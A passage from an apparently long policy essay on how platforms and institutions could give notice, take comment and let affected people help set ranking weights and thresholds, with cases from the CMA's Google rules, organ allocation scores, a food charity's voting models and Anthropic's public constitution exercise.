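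Britain has gone further with Google. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)'s *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, issued in June 2026, gives Google until 17 December to comply. Google must give 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can respond to, such as a new penalty for sites that hijack the browser's back button, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain, such as a new language model for interpreting searches. It must also take feedback from publishers. If at least 50 of them comment on a change within 30 business days of its taking effect, Google must pass the details to the CMA.

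Publishers may use the feedback process to report that a change is damaging a market in ways that go beyond the change's purpose. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, the process is not meant for objections to that purpose, or for one publisher's complaint that it has dropped below another. If Google decides to favour local websites, a publisher can't use the process to argue that favouring them is a mistake. In an agency's comment period, by contrast, people often attack the purpose of a rule first.

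Workers have the strongest right to a reply. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a company must consult workers' representatives before it introduces or substantially changes an automated system that monitors workers or makes decisions about them. EU rules on consultation entitle the representatives to a meeting and a reasoned response to their opinion. If the company has more than 250 workers in a country, it must also pay the reasonable cost of an expert to advise them. A company that planned to raise its drivers' rating cutoff from 4.5 to 4.7 would probably have to consult. The right to be consulted covers only workers in an employment relationship, though self-employed drivers can still get information about the system and a human review of decisions against them. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

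| Duty | Notice in advance? | Reasons? | Must the company hear objections? | Must it reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's news bargaining code | 14 days, but only for designated platforms | A description of the change and its effect | No | No |
| EU platform-to-business regulation | 15 days for changed terms | For the importance of ranking parameters | Only complaints about how it has treated a business | Yes, to those complaints |
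| Digital Services Act, Article 14 | No fixed period | No | No | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | No | For the importance of ranking parameters | No | No |
| UK requirement for Google | 30 or 15 business days | Yes | Yes, but not to the purpose of a change | Only when its staff have acted against a particular site |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes, in time for consultation | Yes | Yes, from workers' representatives | Yes, with reasons |

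### Raising the weight on comments from 1 to 5

Suppose the feed in the example near the start gives likes, comments and shares a weight of 1 each, and the company wants to raise only the weight on comments, to 5. The score of Post A, which people tend to like, would rise from 0.12 to 0.16. The score of Post B, which they tend to comment on, would rise from 0.10 to 0.26, moving it ahead of Post A.

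A useful notice might contain the following, with invented details.

| Part of the notice | What the company publishes |
|---|---|
| The change | From 1 March, comments count 5 instead of 1. Likes and shares still count 1 |
| The purpose | More conversation between users |
| Alternatives it considered | A weight of 3, a weight of 5 only for exchanges between friends, and no change |
| Evidence about readers | A four-week test on 1 percent of users, with its effect on comments, on reports of abuse and on whether people wanted the posts they saw |
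| Evidence about suppliers | How many publishers would gain or lose more than a fifth of their reach, by size, country and subject |
| What the company doesn't know | How suppliers will change what they post |
| Later check | Results after six months, set beside these forecasts |

The company has to list all three weights. Otherwise it could get the same order of posts by leaving comments at 1 and cutting likes and shares to 0.2, and truthfully announce that the weight on comments had not changed.

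Like the experiments on readers, the company's own test can't show how suppliers will respond, but comments on the proposed change could help the company predict this. A publisher might explain that its readers rarely comment on obituaries or bus timetables, and a charity might warn that people comment most when they are angry. Suppliers who planned to exploit the change would keep quiet, but their rivals might speak up. A comment period might have prompted a warning like the Polish party's before Facebook's 2018 change, rather than more than a year afterward.

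Anyone could comment, including voters who have never had an account. Deciding who belongs to the public matters less here than in the previous section, because commenting gives nobody control over the result. But the company should take particular care to answer suppliers who have no comparable way to reach an audience, since the weights bind them most. After reading the responses, it might settle on a weight of 3 and exclude from the score any comments in threads that users have reported for abuse. B would still beat A, by 0.18 to 0.14, and the company would explain why it had accepted the charity's argument but rejected the publisher's.

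Some changes would need no advance comment. The company could fix a bug that had set the weight to 50, provided it had recorded 5 as the intended value. It could retrain its prediction model if the order of posts barely changed, run small and brief tests, and keep its spam detection methods secret. A test of a cutoff that removed drivers would not count as small, however brief.

### Too many changes, and too many spammers

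A large company could not run this procedure for every change it makes. Google has reported making more than 4,000 changes to its search engine in a single year, and it runs many more experiments. If each needed a 30-day comment period, engineers would spend much of their time writing notices that few people would read.

A materiality threshold is the usual way to limit notice and comment to changes that matter. The CMA's version exempts minor everyday improvements, as well as tests on a small share of searches before Google decides to launch a feature. However, a threshold can miss small changes that add up to a large one. X increased its weight on "not interested" by 29 percent in four steps, and a threshold of 10 percent per change could have missed every step. According to the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), some respondents asked it to take account of cumulative effects,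 but its final definition does not mention them.

A threshold based on the combined effect of changes would avoid this problem. A company might have to give notice when all the changes since its last announcement would together reduce the reach of more than 5 percent of its suppliers by a fifth. These figures are only illustrative. Such a threshold would also cover retrained models.

Advance notice can help people who want to cheat. A spammer who knows that comments will count five times as much can buy fake comments before the change takes effect. This is a good reason for the company to keep secret how it detects fake comments, but a weaker reason to hide that comments will count for more, because suppliers would soon work that out anyway. Google announced its penalty for hijacking the back button two months before enforcement was due to begin. Sites had to know about the rule to obey it,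 and Google could announce it without revealing how it would find offenders.

The CMA lets Google withhold anything that could help people manipulate results. It also lets Google withhold sensitive commercial information, but Google must then tell the CMA what it left out and why. The same requirement would be sensible for information withheld to prevent manipulation, since otherwise a company could call any awkward fact a security risk.

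These two objections are much weaker for scores. A lender seldom changes its cutoff thousands of times a year, and an applicant who learns that it will rise from 600 to 620 can't do much to cheat. She might pay off a debt first, which the lender would presumably welcome.

### Floods of comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them in support of repeal, and one college student produced 7.7 million against it. Language models now make it easy to give each fake comment its own wording.

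A flood of comments does the most damage when the number of comments matters, as it did under Facebook's 7,000-comment rule. If the company has to answer each argument rather than each commenter, it can answer a million copies of the same argument once. It would still have to find the few original comments among the copies. Software can help group the comments, and a reviewer could check a sample of those the software set aside.

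Under the CMA's threshold of 50 publishers, several messages from one publisher count as one, but separate brands count as separate publishers even if the same group owns them. A media group with 50 websites could therefore reach the threshold alone, while an industry of 20 independent price-comparison sites could not reach it even if all of them were failing. The CMA can take up a change on its own initiative, which partly solves the problem if somebody tells it what is happening.

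Lobbies can influence a consultation without fake comments because they can afford to prepare good ones. The CMA made its rule for Google through a public consultation between January and June 2026, and the outcome shows how much a well-prepared company can gain. The CMA had proposed 30 business days' notice for every material change. It halved that for changes publishers could not respond to, after Google argued that longer delays would hold back improvements. Google also suggested the figure of 50 complaints and persuaded the CMA to drop an independent audit at the start. Some publishers asked for three to six months' notice of major changes but did not get it.

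Google lost other arguments. For example, it wanted an exemption for tests of improvements to existing features, but the CMA automatically exempted only tests of new features. The CMA also published its reasons for each decision, so a publisher who thinks Google won too much can see where and why. This process is better than private lobbying, though it does not make the two sides equal. Paying for an expert to help the weaker side, as required under the Platform Work Directive, would reduce the imbalance. Surveying a random sample of suppliers could also show what those who never comment think.

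### Emergencies and unanswered objections

Waiting 30 business days, or six weeks, is far too long when a feed is spreading a false evacuation order. The company should act first, publish the change within a couple of days and take comments afterwards, much as Australia's code allows notice to be given afterwards. The danger is that companies will claim emergencies too often. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies had skipped the proposal stage for about 35 percent of major rules over eight years, often by claiming good cause. To discourage this, an emergency change could expire after 60 days unless the company had put it through the normal procedure.

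The hardest problem is that a company can run a comment period properly and still ignore the comments. Agencies answer serious objections because a court may otherwise strike down the rule. Facebook faced no such risk in 2012, and publishers dealing with Google can only hope that the CMA will take an interest. People who write careful comments and get no answer will reasonably stop writing them, and the company can then cite their silence as agreement.

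An outside reviewer could do part of a court's job by checking whether the company had released its evidence and answered the significant objections, and by sending a change back if the company had not. The company would still choose the weights and so keep its editorial judgment, although an American court might still object to a law that required a feed to undergo review. Van Loo's appeals body, with judges whom the platforms pay for but do not select, could do this work. The private network that allocates donated organs in the United States provides some precedent, since it asks for public comment on a formula before the formula takes effect.

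A company could also set up a reviewer voluntarily, but it would have to give up the power to abolish the reviewer on its own. If it could withdraw its promise of comment and review on seven days' notice, the promise would protect people only until the first change the company badly wanted to make. Facebook's rules let users vote on whether to abolish their own votes, but set a quorum they had no realistic chance of meeting.

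## Public participation in setting objectives

Participatory objective-setting lets affected people help choose a system's objective, weights or thresholds. It involves them earlier than a comment period, which lets people object to a weight that a company has already proposed.

Participation can give people very different amounts of power. A ride-hailing company that wants a new rating cutoff could survey its drivers and remain free to ignore their answers. It could let them vote for any cutoff between 4.5 and 4.7. Drivers would then choose the number, but the company would have chosen the range and decided to use star ratings at all. Or it could let an elected drivers' council set both the cutoff and the measure behind it, with nobody able to overrule the council. A company might describe all three as participation, so it helps to ask who decides when the participants and the company disagree.

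### Turning judgments into weights

Most people can say that medical urgency matters more than time on a waiting list, but few could say that urgency deserves a weight of 0.75. One solution is to ask them how many times as important urgency is. If participants answer three, and the two weights must add up to 1, urgency gets 0.75 and waiting time gets 0.25.

| | Urgency | Waiting time | Score with weights 0.75 and 0.25 | Score with equal weights |
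|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Patient B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.65 |

Patient A gets the organ if urgency counts three times as much as waiting time, and Patient B gets it if the two count equally. The order changes at a ratio of 1.75, so participants don't have to agree on an exact ratio. If their answers ranged from 2 to 5, Patient A would come first under all of them.

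With three or more factors, people start to contradict themselves. Someone might say that urgency is three times as important as waiting time, and waiting time twice as important as distance from the donor. To be consistent, she would have to say that urgency is six times as important as distance, but she might say four. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method from the 1970s, asks people to compare factors two at a time and finds the weights that fit their answers as well as possible. In this case it gives urgency about 62.5 percent, waiting time 24 percent and distance 13.5 percent, which makes urgency about 4.6 times as important as distance.

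The formula includes rating scales as well as weights. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the American rules for allocating donated organs, uses scores of this kind. OPTN (2025) distinguishes a factor's weight from its rating scale, which determines how much preference patients get within that factor. Suppose that in the example a full mark for waiting time means ten years, so Patient A has waited two years and Patient B nine. If the designers stretch the scale to twenty years, the patients' marks for waiting fall to 0.1 and 0.45. With equal weights, Patient A now wins by 0.45 to 0.425, which reverses the order without any change to the weights. Participants who choose only the weights can therefore lose control of the result to whoever sets the scales.

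### Kidneys and lungs

David Robinson tells the history of the American kidney score in *Voices in the Code* (2022). The old rule relied heavily on how long patients had waited. In 2007 the transplant network's kidney committee presented a score that would send kidneys where they would add the most years of life. This objective favoured the young, and patients and doctors objected to it at a public meeting in Dallas. A later version would have matched most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but federal officials warned that this might be unlawful age discrimination.

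The kidney allocation rule that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. It first offers the 20 percent of kidneys likely to last longest to the 20 percent of adults likely to live longest after a transplant, and waiting time plays a large part in distributing the rest. It also counts waiting time from the day a patient started dialysis instead of the day she joined the list. This helped people whose doctors had referred them late, many of whom were Black.

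Public objections therefore changed the objective, which Facebook's users never did. But the process took about ten years, longer than most sick people can follow a committee's work, and the legal warning probably did more than the comments to end age matching.

OPTN has since tried to involve the public more directly. In December 2018 its Board decided to move every organ to a single points score. For kidneys and pancreases, OPTN invited the public to help its committees rank the factors through an Analytic Hierarchy Process exercise. The committees would then write a proposal for public comment, and the Board would vote on it. The new kidney score had not taken effect when the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, stopped the work. According to HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025), OPTN had to pause all new policy on these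 scores while it dealt with organs that were going to patients out of the official order.

*Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* reports that lung allocation had already switched to the new kind of score in March 2023. Early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under it, according to *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026). The Board then changed the weights, as described in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

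| Factor | Share of points before | Share of points after |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival for a year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival for five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 15 | 14.2 |
| Access for children and for people who once donated an organ | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency, mainly how near the patient is | 10 | 15 |

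Moving five points sounds like a small change. But placement used to count 40 percent as much as urgency, and it now counts 64 percent as much. Imagine two patients who differ in only two respects: one rates 0.6 on urgency and 0.2 on placement, and the other rates 0.3 and 0.9. Under the old weights the more urgent patient leads by 17 points to 16.5 on these two factors. Under the new ones the nearer patient leads by 20.6 to 17.2. (The Board also replaced the scale for distance, which this example leaves alone.)

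The network normally asks for comments before a change like this. Minutes from OPTN (2026) record that the Board instead approved this one as an emergency action on 20 November 2025, in response to a directive from HRSA. The network's lung committee, whose members include transplant recipients, had unanimously opposed it. In February the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote to ask for an explanation. The new weights took effect in May, and people could comment on them until 3 July.

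HRSA had a serious reason to act, because its analysis linked the 2023 score to a rise in lungs going to patients out of order. A score cannot protect patients if the people placing organs ignore it. They may be skipping patients because a distant hospital is hard to reach in time. But OPTN expected the change to reduce the problem without solving it, and critics pointed to early modelling that suggested more deaths among high-risk patients on the waiting list. The timetable also makes the claim of an emergency hard to accept, because more than five months passed between the vote and the new weights, long enough for an ordinary comment period.

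Nearly 350 people had objected through the Lung Transplant Foundation's website by the time the foundation made its final appeal. Many comments repeated the foundation's template, so their number is weak evidence of what patients in general think. LifeLink of Georgia, which recovers organs from donors, wrote a more useful comment. It shared the Board's worry about organs being allocated out of order and accepted the Board's right to decide, but asked the Board to explain why it had rejected its own experts' advice. Patients had seats on the committee with the most expertise on lungs but had no way to stop the change.

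### A food charity that let people vote by model

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff used to choose who received each donation. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but a poorer neighbourhood farther away may need it more.

For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues let about two dozen staff, donors, volunteers and recipients build the rule for ranking donation recipients. Each person chose between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in distance, local poverty, size and time since their last donation. Software inferred from these choices how much each factor mattered to that person. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then choose whichever of the two represented them better.

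The researchers combined people's models by voting instead of averaging everyone's weights. When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and each recipient gets points for its place in each ranking. With three recipients, for example, first place might earn 2 points, second place 1 and third place none. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the most weight to the charity's staff, who knew the whole operation.

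Lee and colleagues tested the system on past donations. It sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making volunteers travel noticeably farther. Participants thought the process was fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in how staff had made decisions. The system gave staff a list of suggested recipients, so a dispatcher could still choose another recipient.

This is the most complete example of people choosing weights, but the conditions were unusually good because the charity had no profits to protect and everyone involved wanted the food to reach people. A ride-hailing company's drivers and passengers would have more to disagree about.

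### A constitution for a language model

Anthropic, an AI company, trains its Claude models partly on a set of written principles called a "constitution". During training, a model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to write principles and vote on them. The organizers used Polis, software that groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that different groups support. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

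About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public version and compared it with one trained on the company's version. The two were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public version showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The clearest effect on a product came in 2024, when Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from the exercise and added it to Claude's constitution.

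Anthropic kept final control throughout. Its researchers and their partners wrote the opening examples, removed statements they considered irrelevant, merged similar ones and decided how much agreement a principle needed. The company then decided which results to use.

Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) objects that Anthropic's constitution reflects the company's own values and is not grounded in a political community. Abiri proposes that citizens deliberate on the principles that govern AI models, then write and adopt a constitution themselves. Special courts would apply the principles to disputed cases, and companies would train their models on both the constitution and the rulings. The courts matter because a principle such as "be fair" gives a model little guidance until somebody has applied it to examples.

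The proposal addresses the complaint about who writes the rules better than a company's survey does. But it is harder to apply to a feed, because a ranking formula works with numbers. Citizens might agree that a feed should not reward cruelty, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as cruel and how many places a cruel post should drop.

### Citizen boards with a veto

Aytac's *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* proposes giving citizens chosen by lottery final control over ranking and recommendation algorithms. Every very large social network and search engine would have a 51-member board in each country to oversee its algorithms. Members would serve for three years, be selected to reflect both the population and the platform's users, and be paid enough for people without savings to take part.

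A board could freeze an algorithm, veto a new one or order the company to introduce one, but it would have to justify each decision in public. Courts could check that a decision concerned public debate and did not violate free speech or discrimination law, but they could not overturn it for being unwise.

Few board members could write ranking code, so the country's ten largest parties would each appoint an expert to train and advise them. Members could also make rival experts argue in front of them and judge whose reasoning was sounder. To get a new algorithm, the board would describe the effects it wanted, hire a university or a team inside the company to build it, and check whether those effects appeared. Campaign groups that collected enough signatures could send speakers to the hearings where the board chose its priorities.

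Aytac prefers public participation to competition for two reasons. A large network is valuable to public debate because so many people are on it, so breaking it up would destroy some of that value and still leave companies in charge of the pieces. A market in which users picked their own algorithms would spread power more widely, but Aytac worries that people would lose a shared place to argue. That worry may be exaggerated, since a few popular feeds draw most of the audience for Bluesky's custom feeds.

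His argument against state control is stronger. Citizens use public debate to hold politicians to account, so letting politicians decide what becomes visible would be like letting a defendant choose the jury. People chosen by lottery cannot seek re-election, and lobbyists cannot groom them in advance. However, a jury usually sits for days or weeks, while these fifty-one people would have power over Facebook for three years. Because their identities would be known, they would face heavy lobbying once in office.

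A board of 51 can also misrepresent the public by chance. If 45 percent of citizens favour a proposal, a randomly chosen board has about a 24 percent chance of having a majority in favour. Choosing members to match the population by age or income helps only if opinions on the proposal vary with those traits. Hearing the evidence may change members' minds, which is one purpose of the board, but it may also leave them with views that most citizens don't share.

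Some democratic theorists object that nobody elects such boards. Aytac replies that the boards would take power from companies, which nobody elected either. An elected legislature would also have to create the boards, giving them the public authorisation that Meta's Oversight Board lacks. But in the United States, a law that gave citizens a veto over a feed that applies its own editorial standards would probably violate the First Amendment.

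The boards represent citizens in general because Aytac is concerned with the health of public debate, in which he thinks citizens have comparable interests. But a randomly selected board might include none of the small publishers that a feed's weights constrain most, so publishers would depend on the hearings to make their case. The design would suit driver ratings or tenant scores even less, because hardly anyone on the board would be subject to them.

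### Designing with the people affected

*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users, creators and others design recommenders alongside engineers. At present, a company's designers usually come up with an idea, test it on old data, perhaps show it to a few users and then run an experiment on many more. Users take part mainly through their reactions, often without knowing they are taking part, and the designers decide which reactions count. A user who thinks the feed should stop counting clicks cannot express that by clicking on a post.

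Co-design grew out of projects with Scandinavian trade unions, which wanted workers to influence the technology they used. It usually takes place in workshops where participants tell stories, try rough models and suggest changes. In such a workshop, ride-hailing drivers might argue that stars measure charm and propose counting confirmed safety complaints per 1,000 trips, an idea that would not come out of a vote on whether the minimum star rating should be 4.5 or 4.7.

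Ekstrand and colleagues note that early work on co-design treated power as central, and that people in a project hold different kinds of power. The project leader often picks the team and distributes the money, while ordinary participants mostly influence the design by trying it out. A company could run an excellent workshop and then shelve the result, so drivers would still need a contract, a law or a union agreement to make it binding.

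### A rule that each person can adjust

A deliberative poll asks people to consider arguments before they vote. If thousands of people submit arguments, some system has to choose the few that each voter sees, and that choice may affect the vote. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) proposes a published rule for choosing them. The rule uses only how many voters endorsed an argument and which other arguments it rebuts or supports. Anyone can check why the rule chose an argument, and each voter can change how much weight it gives to the links between arguments.

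Syed and colleagues ran about 17,000 simulations to measure what is lost through this openness. The arguments on simulated voters' screens covered a share of the available reasons only 0.035 below the best any method could have achieved, on a scale from 0 to 1. But when every submission gave real reasons, the rule covered no more of them than a random selection did. It had a clearer advantage in placing a range of reasons near the top of the list, and when some submissions contained no reasons.

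The choice of weights mattered most when a group flooded the poll with arguments that all gave the same reasons. Coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34 when the rule weighted every link equally, but only to 0.44 when it adjusted for the number of authors. Few people change default settings, so most voters would see a narrower debate if the default were bad. Whoever picks the default would therefore have much of the power the design is supposed to give voters.

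Simulated voters also cannot show whether real people would understand the settings or vote more wisely. Syed and colleagues point out that a platform that offers such a rule can withdraw it. They propose that participants keep their own copies of the arguments and run the rule on their own computers, which is practical for a poll but much less so for Facebook.

### Who takes part and who writes the questions

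People who volunteer for public participation exercises rarely resemble the people the rule affects. Stray and colleagues refined their list of values for recommenders with help from about 40 people from the Partnership on AI, whose members are companies, universities, charities and media organisations. Such a group can point out that privacy conflicts with usefulness, but it has no mandate to decide how much privacy the public should give up.

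A lottery helps if it gives enough seats to the people most affected. If one driver in five works full-time, a plain lottery among drivers would give most of the seats to part-timers, who have less to lose from a high cutoff. The organiser could reserve half the seats for full-timers, but someone has to choose that share. The Pittsburgh project let participants decide the balance between groups, though the researchers had already decided who would participate.

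The wording of a question can also settle much of the answer. In 2022 Meta brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries for an online forum. Meta picked the subject, bullying in virtual-reality spaces, and kept the final decision. The participants could not choose to discuss Facebook's ranking. A company that asks whether comments should count three or five times as much as likes has already decided that the feed should reward reactions. Aytac's hearings would partly remedy this by letting participants add questions. The company could also publish the questions it refused to ask.

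It is hard to tell whether a company is consulting the public only for show. A company that adopts few suggestions may be ignoring people, or it may already agree with them, as Anthropic did with about half of the public's ideas. The company can make this easier to judge by saying in advance which results it will adopt automatically and promising written reasons for rejecting any others. If it will not commit to anything before it hears the answers, participants should assume that they are giving only advice.

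### Conflicts and bad measures

Discussion does not resolve every disagreement. *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* describes focus groups in which people accepted that somebody had to choose between patients, but no group could agree on the criteria. Averaging participants' preferences could produce a weight that nobody wanted. For example, if half of them gave urgency a weight of 0.9 and the other half gave it 0.1, the average would be 0.5.

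A weight may also be the wrong way to express what someone believes. The lung score originally gave children 20 points out of 100, so an adult with enough points from other factors could still come before a child. A person who thinks children should always come first can't express that by asking for 25 points. She wants a fixed priority, and participants would have to choose between that and a points system before discussing numbers. A fair vote can settle which rule to use, and the losers may accept it because they had an equal say, but the disagreement will remain.

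Even if everyone agrees on an objective, the system may measure something slightly different. Facebook wanted to encourage meaningful conversation, but it counted comments, so it also rewarded quarrels. In 2018 the US organ transplant network (OPTN) began giving higher priority to heart patients on certain temporary pumps, because needing one was a sign of urgency. Doctors then used those pumps much more often. Some of those patients surely needed them, but a pump had also become a way to move up the list, so it became a less reliable sign of who was sickest.

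Participants can guard against this by choosing both what to aim for and how to check the results, and by meeting again once the results are in. A drivers' council that set a cutoff of 4.6 to keep dangerous drivers off the road could ask, a year later, how many of the drivers who lost their work had ever received a confirmed safety complaint.
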